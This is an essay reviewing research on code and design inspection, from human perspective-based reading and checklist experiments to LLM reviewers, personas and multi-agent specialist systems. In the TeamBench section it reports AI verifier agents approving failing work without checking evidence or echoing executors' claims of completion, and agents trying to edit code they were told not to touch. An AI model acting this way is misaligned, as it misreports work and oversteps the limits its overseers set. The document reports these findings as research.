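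These students found roughly half the share of defects that the NASA developers had found in similar documents. When people find so few defects with either technique, an experiment of this size is unlikely to detect a moderate difference between the two. The Brazilian results therefore don't rule out a gain like the one at NASA, but they provide little support for it.

### Why the results disagree

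In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis of team recall and found no clear positive effect. On requirements documents, perspective teams did better than ad hoc teams but worse than checklist teams. Ciolkowski also found "strong indicators of researcher bias".

The average is hard to interpret. Madeyski and Kitchenham (2015) documented the 21-row data set as *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, and corrected and reanalysed it as part of their work on making effects from different experimental designs comparable. The gap between 1.08 and 0.76 at Bosch illustrates the problem.

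The bias deserves more attention than the average. Laitenberger co-wrote the NASA paper on perspectives and led the two experiments in which perspectives clearly beat a checklist. Bias could arise without dishonesty, because the same researchers prepared both techniques in each experiment. At Bosch they took the checklist questions from general lists and books on C, and a checklist built from the mistakes that Bosch developers actually make might have done better. For the design experiment they found no suitable checklist and wrote one from scratch. At Bosch the researchers also decided which unexpected reports counted as true defects.

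On the other hand, researchers' allegiance to a technique doesn't guarantee a result in its favor. Basili and Shull, who helped write the NASA paper, also co-wrote the Brazilian report. Lanubile, who also worked on the NASA paper, took part in the unsuccessful replication of the scenarios. Cheng and Jeffery's own scenarios did worse than ad hoc reading.

The favourable experiments differed from the others in several respects besides who ran them. Training is a more likely explanation for the different results than the kind of document. The Bosch course lasted two and a half days and explained each technique in detail before people used it. The Osaka students had worked with the systems a week earlier, but they got only about 20 minutes of explanation before the inspection. The kind of document can't be the whole explanation, because UML diagrams produced both the best and the worst results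 for perspectives, and requirements documents also produced mixed results.

It also matters whether people follow the procedure. At Bosch and in the design experiment, the researchers looked at the documents that perspective readers had produced and concluded that the readers had used the technique. That check was worthwhile because people don't seem to like perspectives much. When asked which technique was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 Bosch developers chose the checklist and only 11 chose perspectives.

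The effect of experience is harder to assess. Both clear wins over a checklist came from practitioners, while the students in Osaka and Brazil showed little or no benefit. But in Brazil, more experienced students didn't do better with perspectives, though they seemed to do slightly better with the checklist. In the first run, the least experienced student had the highest rate of any perspective reader, at about seven defects an hour. At Bosch, scores varied less among perspective teams than among checklist teams. Perhaps a detailed procedure makes up for some of what weaker readers lack and helps strong readers less. That would fit what the less experienced NASA developers said about it, but none of these experiments had enough people to test the idea.

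All these explanations are hard to separate because the experiments that favored perspectives used practitioners, trained them carefully, verified that they followed the procedure, compared perspectives with a generic checklist, and involved a researcher who had helped study the technique from the beginning. Separating these factors would require someone with no stake in perspectives to train professionals equally well in both techniques, using a checklist written by supporters of checklists.

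All of these experiments also count every defect equally, which may hide an advantage in finding the most important ones. *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin, 2003) tested a technique in which readers follow descriptions of how people will use the system and concentrate on what matters most to those people. Readers using it were better and faster than checklist readers at finding the faults most critical to users. A technique could do this with the same overall recall as a checklist, and for many purposes it would be the better choice.

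### What this supports about people, and about code

Trained readers with a specific procedure seem likely to find more defects in requirements documents than readers left to themselves. The first experiments and the meta-analysis support this, although two of the three attempts to replicate the original scenario experiment failed. It is much less certain that perspectives beat a checklist. A gain of 10 to 15 points in team recall is possible when readers are well trained and do the work the procedure requires. Merely handing out perspectives in place of a decent checklist is likely to produce a smaller gain, and may well produce worse results than the checklist.

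Very little of this evidence concerns code. Of these experiments, only the one at Bosch tests perspectives on code, and its 60 developers came from one business unit. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite two results that favour checklists. In a 2002 experiment on object-oriented code, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood found the checklist the most effective of the techniques they compared. Wohlin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year from 21 data sets on requirements and 10 on code, though comparing scores across separate experiments mixes the effect of the technique with differences between readers and documents.

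The Bosch developers also had advantages that reviewers often lack. They read complete modules of under a thousand lines, had as much time as they wanted, and could check every function against a specification that they could assume was correct. The analyst and tester perspectives both depend on that specification, because each ends by comparing the code with it. A reviewer who gets a change to a large program and a two-line description of its purpose can still write the analyst's summary or the tester's cases, but has much less to compare them with.

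## When does a checklist help, and what should be on it?

A checklist is the easiest reading technique to give to someone reviewing a small change to a large program, because it takes little training and doesn't require a full specification to compare the code with. But a checklist can work as well as perspectives and still be no better than no instructions. In Porter and Votta's experiments on requirements, reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers without instructions. On code, telling people in one sentence which kind of defect matters has helped them far more than giving them a list of questions about that kind of defect.

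### People reviewing code

Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections that engineers in industry carried out over three years, and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individuals found about 53% of the faults on average, but the number of faults they found per hour varied by a factor of ten. With that much variation, even an analysis of 308 inspections could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one. The checklist did best in Dunsmore, Roper and Wood's experiment on object-oriented code, but this doesn't contradict Hatton's result, because they compared the checklist with other procedures and not with open-ended review.

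Two direct comparisons using students as reviewers had different results. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) report in *Less is More* that Oladele and Adedayo found that students with a checklist caught more defects and made half as many false reports, while Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in efficiency. Braz and colleagues' own experiment is more informative because it separates the effect of the checklist from the effect of telling reviewers to look for a certain kind of defect.

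The researchers recruited 150 people online, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of new Java code that registered users on a website. The code contained two vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers had tried to remove every other fault.

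The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first got no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third got the same information and 22 questions, which the researchers had cut down from a 78-item list by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. The fourth got only seven questions, all relevant to this code.

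| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 | Recall on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% | 54% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% | 57% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Reviewers without the instruction found 8 vulnerabilities and missed 58, while those with it found 127 and missed 107. Recall was therefore about four and a half times higher with the instruction, still a much larger effect than that of any reading technique in the experiments on requirements. Adding a checklist made no detectable difference, although with about 40 people in each group, a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone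 unnoticed.

The reviewers' own explanations suggest why. One person in the first group admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", a problem that a single sentence can fix. But people who had a list and still missed MD5 mostly said that they didn't know enough. One of them "wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A reminder to check the algorithm doesn't help someone who thinks the algorithm is fine. (They gave these reasons after learning what they had missed, so the explanations may be a little too neat.)

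An instruction to look for security faults may make reviewers overlook ordinary errors, such as logic errors. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because the code was supposed to contain no ordinary errors.

Perhaps people need more help using a checklist. In another experiment, 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India reviewed three changes to a text editor. Some worked in their own way, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided version of it. The guided version took them through the same items one class and method at a time and highlighted the relevant code. It was meant to reduce cognitive load, the amount a reviewer has to keep in mind at once.

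The reviewers found too few defects for the comparison to be very informative. Average recall was 12.5% on the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% on the two large ones, with the last figure equal to roughly one defect for every four or five reviewers. The plain checklist seemed to help on the hardest change and the guided one on the smallest, but reviewers using the guided checklist took about half an hour longer. A lower cognitive load wasn't clearly better either, since reviewers who reported a higher load on the small change found more of its defects.

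Every defect related to at least one checklist item, so gaps in the list can't explain the low scores. Most of these developers rarely reviewed code, and on the large changes they correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did. People who don't understand a method can't answer a checklist question about it.

### Telling a model what to look for

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with models in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They gave six models the source code of four plugins for WordPress, the software behind more than 42% of all websites. Each plugin contained a vulnerability that had been published with a working attack in September or October 2025.

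The researchers wrote five prompts. The shortest consisted of "Find vuln." and little more than ground rules, such as not searching the internet. The second gave the model the role of a security researcher and asked for faults in OWASP's ten main categories of risk. The third was longer, with a more detailed role and a four-step procedure. The last two repeated the second and third but replaced the ten categories with the one class of vulnerability that the plugin contained, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run database commands. Each model reviewed each plugin three times with each prompt, for 360 reviews in all.

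Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the known vulnerability in 63% of its reviews. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 each found it in 48%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 47%, and two Qwen models in 37% and 35%. Prompts that named the vulnerability's class generally did better than open-ended ones, and long versions did about as well as short ones. One exception was MiniMax, which did best with the short prompt about ten categories and worst with the long prompt that named the class.

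The prompt always named the right class, so this result is an upper bound on what a checklist could achieve by naming classes. A reviewer who doesn't yet know what is wrong would have to name several, and naming them all in one prompt weakens the hint. Neef and colleagues suggest repeating the prompt for the most common and dangerous classes, but ten classes would take ten reviews, which would be fairly compared only with the pooled results of ten open-ended reviews. Most of the class-specific reviews would also be looking for something that isn't there, which gives the model more chances to make false reports. The researchers couldn't check all the roughly 1,600 findings, so the number of false ones is unknown.

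Four plugins are also very few, and for the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, the comparison between prompts rests on only two of them. Those models found one vulnerability whichever prompt they got, and no model found another in any of its 90 reviews.

Naming a vulnerability's class in the prompt does not always help the reviewer find it. Every model missed one cross-site scripting vulnerability, although the prompt named that class in 36 of the 90 reviews. The plugin escaped text from visitors, neutralising characters that a browser might treat as code, but then rewrote the escaped text in a way that let an attacker's code back in. Models that looked at the relevant lines concluded that the escaping made them safe. The attack also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code. The failure still looks a lot like the problem with MD5, where the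 reviewer looks in the right place and wrongly decides that everything is fine.

### Does a longer security prompt help?

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested a prompt that is closer to a real checklist. They ran DeepSec, an open-source tool that picks out suspicious files and has a model investigate them, on about 150 files from a program that companies run in production. The program's vulnerabilities weren't public at the time.

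Their minimal prompt asked for security vulnerabilities and said little else. The engineered prompt added five things:

- the role of "a world-class security researcher" who thinks like an attacker
- a scale for rating severity
- a table of about 27 vulnerability categories, ending with a row for anything else
- a catalogue of ways to get around login and permission checks
- guidance on ruling out false reports, such as checking whether the program has already made the input safe

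After the review, each model reconsidered its own findings in a fresh session. The findings it kept then had to pass review by a different model and be shown to be real faults. The table shows the average of two runs. A false report here is a finding that the model kept but the later checks rejected or couldn't confirm.

| Model | Confirmed findings, minimal | Confirmed findings, engineered | False reports, minimal | False reports, engineered | Cost per run, minimal | Cost per run, engineered |
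|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% | $99.70 | $108.20 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% | $6.40 | $19.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3% | 28.4% | $13.30 | $70.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3% | 20.8% | $0.12 | $0.22 |

All four models found more vulnerabilities with the engineered prompt than with the minimal one, but GPT-5.5's gain could easily be chance. It found 88 and 72 in its two runs with the minimal prompt, and 91 and 82 in its two with the engineered prompt. For each of the other models, both engineered runs found more than either minimal run.

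The false-report rate fell for three models and more than doubled for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 went from about 5 false reports per run to about 28, while gaining 41 confirmed findings. The added findings probably justify the extra false reports for someone hunting for vulnerabilities in important software, but less so for a team that already ignores half of its review comments.

The engineered prompt changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the category table alone. The role, the guidance on false reports and the catalogue of login problems could each have contributed, and one of them might even have made the results worse.

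A further possible complication is that GLM-5.1 evidently did far more work, since its cost rose fivefold. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran six variants that kept the engineered prompt and added information about the program, such as which functions call which. In these variants, GLM-5.1 averaged between 31.5 and 42.0 confirmed findings, not far above its 30.5 with the minimal prompt, and its runs cost only $13 to $24. Composer-2.5 shows a similar but less consistent pattern.

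The engineered-prompt results without extra information came from a separate part of the study. Either the extra information cancelled most of the prompt's benefit, or those runs differed from the others in more than the prompt. So I would put little weight on the size of GLM-5.1's gain.

### A question or a procedure?

*iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about how to word a check. Senior developers at a company wrote its 38 narrow checks, each aimed at one type of security fault. Before the code goes to any model, an ordinary program scans it and selects the checks that could apply. For example, if the code never reserves memory, the program leaves out the check for unreleased memory.

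A check takes the model through a series of steps, and the more complicated ones end with statements that the model must judge true or false. The check for integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large to store, has two:

1. The code uses the result somewhere dangerous, such as in deciding how much memory to reserve.
2. The code checks the value of one of the numbers in the calculation.

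The system reports a fault only if the first statement is true and the second is false. The model never has to answer the broader question of whether there is an overflow.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 345 programs with real security faults and 337 in which developers had dismissed an earlier report as false. The table compares four ways of instructing the same model, Qwen 2.5. (The scores are weighted averages across types of fault, so F1 doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

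| Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended request for security faults | 74% | 41% | 46% |
| List of fault types in one prompt | 62% | 31% | 39% |
| One question for each relevant type | 75% | 43% | 47% |
| Step-by-step check for each relevant type | 75% | 63% | 64% |

Qwen 2.5 did worse with a plain checklist than with none, and so did DeepSeek R1, whose F1 fell from 48% to 45%. In one example, Qwen had the checklist and reported that an attacker could run system commands through code that never runs any. However, three engineers rated 33% of Qwen's comments as accurate and explicit when it had the checklist, compared with 22% when it didn't.

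Asking separate questions about the relevant types only brought the model's performance back to its level with an open-ended request. The procedures raised F1 by another 17 points, almost entirely by improving recall. Porter, Votta and Basili found the same order among human reviewers when they turned checklist questions into scenarios.

The comparison favours the procedures in some ways. They use more model calls than a single open-ended prompt, and the developers wrote them for the kinds of fault found in their own company's code, which also supplied the test programs. Qwen 2.5 is an old model, and a stronger one may work out many of the steps without being given them. It is unclear which part of a procedure matters most, because removing either the preliminary steps or the true-or-false statements reduced performance by only 2 to 4 points.

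A model also has to report the defects it detects. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a list of defect types as a checklist for 1,438 code changes and measured how often at least one comment led to the same fix that the human developers had made. Asking the model for every issue, instead of the usual request for the most important one, raised this rate from 17% to 22%. The model made about three comments per change instead of one, so part of the gain comes from having more attempts, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

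### Writing items that a reviewer can answer

Many checklist items ask a question without explaining how to answer it. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, give the example "Are there any redundant classes?" They argue that an experienced engineer can answer this from knowledge of similar systems, but a model needs to know which parts of the design to examine and what counts as redundant. Their own prompt for finding ambiguous wording is much narrower and asks for a list of every double negative. Models have improved since then, but people need explicit criteria too, as shown by the reviewers who trusted MD5.

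The faults described so far suggest what better items could look like.

| Broad item | Item with a definite answer |
|---|---|
| Is sensitive data safe? | What does each logging statement write? Is any of it a password or personal information? |
| Is the cryptography strong enough? | Which algorithm protects the stored passwords? Report it if it is MD5. |
| Does the program escape text from users? | Does any code change the text after escaping it? |
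| Are the calculations correct? | For each average, does the divisor count exactly the items in the sum? |

The last item would lead a reviewer to catch the wrong divisor in the function that averages response times. The second item states the fact that some reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study didn't know.

These items are easy to write once someone has found the fault, and they would do well on that fault for the same reason that naming the right class did well in the WordPress experiment. They are worth having only if similar faults recur. A team can check this by writing items from defects its past reviews missed and testing them in later reviews.

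Length probably matters less than wording, at least for short lists. Braz and colleagues found that reviewers did about as well with 22 questions as with seven, though they cite advice to keep a checklist to one page. When the reviewer is a model, the results from *iCodeReviewer* support running each relevant check separately rather than putting a long list in one prompt.

The main risk of a specific checklist is that reviewers stop looking for anything else. In the WordPress experiment, Claude and the Qwen models reported fewer findings when the prompt named a class of fault. They may have made fewer false reports or ignored real faults of other kinds, but the findings weren't checked, so we can't tell which. Galea Curmi and Wilde observed that telling models which functions call which changed the kind of vulnerability they found, even when the total stayed the same. With this information,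 models reported fewer secrets in logs and more cases where an attacker could choose which server the program contacts.

The engineered prompt in DeepSec addresses this risk by telling the model to look for any security issue, including those not in the table. A separate open-ended review is a stronger safeguard because it also shows what the list leaves out. If that review keeps finding the same kind of defect, that kind should be added to the list.

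## Do assigned perspectives help models find more defects?

Many AI review systems give each reviewer an identity instead of a checklist of questions. They run several copies of a model, tell one that it is a security expert and another that it is a tester or an architect, and merge their reports. This resembles perspective-based reading. So far, teams of personas have mostly done no better than one model with a plain prompt, while using five to thirty times as much time or text.

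### Five stages of review against one reviewer

The most direct comparison concerns the Elephant-Goldfish Model, a method for designing software with AI that Google released as a plugin in October 2026. A developer first works out a design in a long conversation with one model session, the "elephant". Fresh sessions, the "goldfish", then review the finished document without having seen that conversation. Agents with different personas review the document in five stages: a high-level review, a comprehension test in which the reader paraphrases the proposal, a technical critique, a second high-level review, and a check of whether someone could start building from it. The plugin then merges their findings into one report.

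Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, compared this report with one from a single fresh reviewer, using 47 public design documents. A model inserted nine defects into each document, three of each kind below. The examples come from a design for chat commands.

- **An omitted decision.** The developer had decided that event logging shouldn't write to disk during tests, but the design no longer mentions this.
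- **A conflict with the conversation.** The developer asked for pending commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the design specifies five minutes.
- **A defect visible in the document.** The design claims that the system emits ten events, and then lists twelve.

For each design, another model session wrote a conversation in which the developer and the model agreed on these decisions. The personas never saw these conversations. Farrag ran the plugin on each document once with Anthropic's Opus model and once with a model called MiMo. Each single reviewer used Opus and ran three times. The table shows recall.

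| Reviewer | Omitted decisions | Conflicts with the conversation | Visible defects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, told which kinds of defect to find | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 50.4% |
| One reviewer, general request | 62.9% | 0.2% | 84.4% | 49.2% |
| Five stages with personas, Opus | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% | 44.9% |
| Five stages with personas, MiMo | 54.6% | 4.3% | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| One reviewer with the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 93.5% |

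The personas found fewer defects than one reviewer and took about five times as long (typically 9.03 minutes per review, compared with 1.81). The single reviewer had an advantage because its prompt named the kinds of defect, so Farrag later repeated its reviews with a general request. The reviewer did nearly as well, finding defects in 624 of 1,269 attempts, compared with 639 when the request was more specific.

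Three single reviews pooled reached 54.4% and took less time than one pass through the five stages (5.79 minutes on average against 9.42). But someone would have to read about 69 findings from the three reviews before removing duplicates, compared with about 21 from the personas. The pool found 51 defects that the personas missed. The personas found 11 that the pool missed, of which nine were omitted decisions and none was a visible defect.

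The size of the personas' disadvantage is uncertain. After correcting for errors by the models that judged the reports, Farrag estimates it at 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 12.5. Under an earlier version of the judging instructions, the gap was 3.9 points, which could be chance. The personas were also about level with the single reviewer on the first 12 documents and 11 points behind on the other 35. But the overall figures understate the gap, because they include many conflicts that neither kind of reviewer could find without the conversation. Of the remaining conflicts, the personas found 67% and the single reviewer found 75%.

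The comparison also leaves out some of what the plugin can do. Farrag gave reviewers only the document, although the plugin can also supply relevant code, and no developer worked through the findings as the method intends. The comprehension test is also meant to show whether a newcomer understands the design, which a good paraphrase can do without finding any seeded defects. Some of the loss comes from merging the stage reports. Adding the separate reports back in raises the personas' recall to 52.0%, slightly above that of one review but still below that of three.

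Recall on seeded defects may not match recall on real ones either. The same family of models prepared the materials and did most of the reviewing, so the defects may be ones that these models find easily. Each report also contained about 18 findings that matched no seeded defect, and nobody established how many were genuine, so the personas could have been better at finding real problems that Farrag didn't plant. Farrag also tried 11 older designs, each with a real defect that developers had later fixed. The single reviewer caught four, the Opus personas three and the MiMo personas five, but 11 designs are too few to show which finds more real defects.

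### What the reviewer has read

Giving the single reviewer the conversation made far more difference than personas did. Its recall on omitted decisions rose by 32 points. Its recall on conflicts rose from almost nothing to 98.3%, partly because Farrag had excluded any conflict that a reviewer flagged from the document alone. Recall on visible defects barely changed, so about 2,000 words of extra reading didn't seem to distract the model. When Farrag tried conversations of about 10,000 words on 15 documents, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions.

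Repeating the review without the conversation would have recovered few of these. Of the 141 decisions removed from the documents, the single reviewer found 79 in all three runs and 43 in none. When given the conversation, it found those 43 in 110 of 129 attempts. The Opus personas found nine of those 43 from the document alone, which suggests that some missing decisions leave clues that a different way of reading can pick up.

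A real conversation would probably help less than these scripted ones. The scripts stated each decision once, in plain terms, while real developers change their minds or leave decisions unstated. The prompt also presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that framing from the effect of the information.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* that extra material helps with code too. They collected past changes to C++ programs at the video company Kuaishou, each of which had introduced a fault that cost the company money. (The percentages imply 45 changes.) They measured how often a model's comments mentioned that fault. A reviewer that saw only the changed lines mentioned it 24% of the time. That rose to 37% when the reviewer also saw how the surrounding code used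 the variables that were assigned values, and to 39% when it was also given information about the functions that the code called.

With almost every way of selecting the surrounding code, reviewers also found some faults that were missed with the others. Reviewers given different material may therefore differ in more useful ways than reviewers given different job titles. The students in Osaka did badly with different diagrams, but each of them was missing part of the design, whereas every selection at Kuaishou started from the whole change.

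### A specialist for every kind of defect

Hydra Reviewer, which Ren and colleagues built in 2025, divides code review among 18 agents. Each covers one aspect of quality, such as security, performance, variable naming or logic. An agent writes a comment on its aspect, then checks the comment and removes anything off topic. Another call to the model filters and summarises the 18 comments. The obvious alternative is to put all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt.

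Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared the two on 328 changes to Java programs. They also built a second pair of reviewers with tools, including ones for predicting defects, suggesting repairs, checking log statements and retrieving related code. In the single-agent version, one agent had all the tools. In the team version, each agent could retrieve related code but had only one of the other tools, and the agents decided among themselves when to hand over the work. All four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini.

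| System | Accurate | Partly accurate | Asks for a change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One merged prompt | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Specialists with tools | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

A token is a short piece of text, typically a word or part of one, and the count covers everything the model reads and writes. The merged prompt used about a thirtieth as much text as the 18 specialists, and its reviews were more accurate, clearer, more concise and more relevant.

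However, the tool-using specialists were 11 points more accurate than the single agent. Li and colleagues describe the single agent as only "slightly" less accurate, but this gap is larger than the 7-point gap in favour of the merged prompt. The specialists did worse on what Li and colleagues call validity, which is whether a review asks for a change that would improve the code. A fifth of the specialists' reviews did not ask for such a change. The specialists also made many more tool calls, so they may have been more accurate because they checked more. A single agent that had to use every tool might do equally well.

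The main argument for specialists is that they miss fewer defects, but these scores hardly test that claim because none of them measures recall. Accuracy scoring also puts a system that comments on 18 subjects at a disadvantage, because a review counts as accurate only if it contains no mistakes. One bad remark about variable names can make a review fail even if it also found a serious bug.

Li and colleagues' other test is more informative. They had another system revise the code according to each review, then counted the remaining problems. Code revised after the 18 specialists' reviews had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 categories than code revised after the merged prompt's reviews. For example, it averaged 1.64 logic errors, compared with 0.94. So the specialists' reviews also seem to have been less useful.

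Models judged the results in all of these tests, and in the revision test their counts agreed only moderately with those of two experienced developers. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. A stronger model might use a specialist's instructions better, but it could also keep track of 18 subjects more easily by itself. Farrag's result with a much newer model suggests that specialists haven't become more useful as models have improved.

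### The gain of 39.7 points

The strongest published claim for specialists came from CodeX-Verify, a system with separate checkers for correctness, security, performance and style. The checkers are fixed-rule programs, not language models. The first version of the CodeX-Verify paper reported that accuracy rose from 32.8% with one checker to 72.4% with all four.

The 32.8% is an average over four checkers with very different scores. The correctness checker alone scored 75.9%, more than the whole team. The security checker scored 20.7%, and the other two scored 17.2% each. Adding these three to the correctness checker therefore made the system slightly worse. The reported gain comes from comparing the team with an average that the three weak checkers lowered.

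The test was also too easy to pass by guessing. It had 29 programs, and the published rates imply that 24 were faulty and five were correct. The performance and style checkers never flagged anything, so they were right only about the five correct programs, an accuracy of 17.2%. A checker that called every program faulty would have scored 82.8%, more than any of the 15 combinations in the paper.

Rajan later re-evaluated the system and retitled the paper *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025). The new version reports that on the original 99 programs, which include those 29, CodeX-Verify was 68.7% accurate, while always answering "buggy" would have been 71.7% accurate. In 60 of the programs, a comment stated what the bug was.

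The new evaluation uses tests to decide whether code is correct. It has 164 pairs of functions, each pair with one faulty and one fixed version, and 300 attempts by two AI agents to repair real bugs in open-source software. Rajan measured each checker by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen piece of faulty code as worse than a randomly chosen piece of correct code. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. CodeX-Verify scored 0.50 on the functions and 0.53 and 0.54 on the two agents' repairs. It gave both functions the same score in 97% of pairs.

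Rajan then tried language models as judges of the repairs. A single judge did well, with an AUC of 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.83 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. However, the models' explanations often cited the real fix, which suggests they had partly memorized the answers. Splitting the judge into four specialists gave no measurable benefit under any of five ways of combining their verdicts. Averaging three runs of the single judge beat averaging the four specialists, and cost less.

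The specialists added little because they mostly repeated each other. Once the correctness specialist had given its verdict, the other three verdicts added only 0.030 bits of information about whether the code would pass its tests. One bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If their judgements had been independent apart from their link to the right answer, they would have added 0.268 bits.

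The 0.268 figure implies that the other specialists' verdicts, on their own, helped predict which repairs would fail. Poor style rarely makes a test fail, so a model told to judge security or style seems to mark code down for faulty logic as well.

This evaluation counts only defects that a test covers, so a specialist gets no credit for finding a security hole that the tests miss. Rajan's result is good evidence against using four specialists to decide whether code works, but much weaker evidence against a separate security review, which looks for problems that ordinary tests often miss.

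### Roles that check other roles

Some systems assign roles by stage of the work instead of by viewpoint. At Kuaishou, several reviewers comment on a change, a "meta-reviewer" merges their comments, a "validator" scores them again, and a translator puts the result into the developers' language. The reviewers all have the same instructions, so adding more of them tests the effect of repeating a review, not the effect of assigning different perspectives.

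When Llama 3.1 405B was shown the code around each changed variable, using three reviewers instead of one raised the share of serious faults found from 27% to 31%, or from 12 to 14 of the 45. The average share of comments that were false alarms also rose, from 83% to 88%. Adding the validator lowered it to 75%, but the share of faults found fell to 20%, less than one reviewer had found without it, because the validator rejected correct comments along with false ones. Lu and colleagues attribute some of these mistakes to errors passed on from earlier stages. The gain from extra reviewers was small compared with the gain from showing the model more code.

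Assigning models the role of verifier has not made them reliable checkers either. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided programming tasks among a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that writes the code, and a verifier that approves or rejects it. Each role had access only to the files and tools it needed. The verifier could read the requirements, the code and the executor's reports but couldn't run anything.

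Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, all fairly small models. Many runs ended without a verdict, and counting those as not approved lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

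In another experiment, which used Gemini 3 Flash for every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst of the three verifiers, so a better one might have been worth keeping.

Kim and colleagues also compared roles enforced by access controls with roles that existed only in the prompt. The teams completed about as many tasks either way, but verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when the ban on editing was only in the prompt and 72 times when access controls enforced it. A system's description of its roles is therefore poor evidence of what its agents do.

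Teams seemed to help on tasks where a single agent struggled. They scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the fifth of tasks where it scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower in the three fifths where it scored highest. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by the single agent's score and then subtracted that same score from the team's. A task on which the single agent was merely unlucky therefore ends up in the lowest group and inflates the team's advantage there. Across all tasks, teams scored half a point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

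### Does an expert title make a model more expert?

Personas could still help if a job title brought out knowledge that a model doesn't normally use. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Personas* with nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, covering factual questions, reasoning and mathematics but not code review. The prompts told the model it was an expert, either in a broad field such as biology or in something much narrower, such as the particular ancient civilisation a question was about.

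Expert personas improved performance or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of persona. The best result was for Llama 3.1 70B with moderately specialised expert personas, which did better on 37% of tasks and worse on none. But Gemma 2 27B with very specialised expert personas did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only 11%.

The benefits were small on average. Each step towards a more specialised expert, such as from history to ancient history, raised accuracy by about 0.8 points, and each step towards the right field raised it by about 0.2 points. In most cases, experts in the right subject, a related subject and an unrelated subject performed about equally well. This is hard to explain if the title works by supplying relevant expertise.

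Irrelevant details sometimes had a larger effect. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That was for the worst of several names or colours on a single task, and the typical effect is much smaller, but it is still a good reason to leave such details out of a reviewer's prompt. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to irrelevant details. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to expect that "You are a world-class security researcher" will help much on its own.

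### Why a persona may do less than a human perspective

In the human experiments, testers at NASA and Bosch had a procedure to follow, and much of the gain seemed to come from that procedure. The experiments never showed that the job title itself helps. Models may also benefit mainly from the procedure, since *iCodeReviewer* gained far more from step-by-step checks than from separate questions. Giving a model a persona without a procedure may therefore lose much of the benefit.

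Most persona systems also don't require reviewers to produce anything besides findings or verdicts. Among the systems above, the only exception is the paraphrase in Google's comprehension test. An agent that only has to comment as a tester can read the document exactly as it would without that role. Rajan's specialists seem to have done roughly this.

People also have more to gain than models from a narrow assignment, because they get tired and can keep only so much in mind. A model can read a whole design from several viewpoints in two minutes. Farrag's single reviewer already found 88% of the visible defects, which leaves little room for any technique to improve on that. Perspectives may help more on large programs or with weaker models, where a single review misses more.

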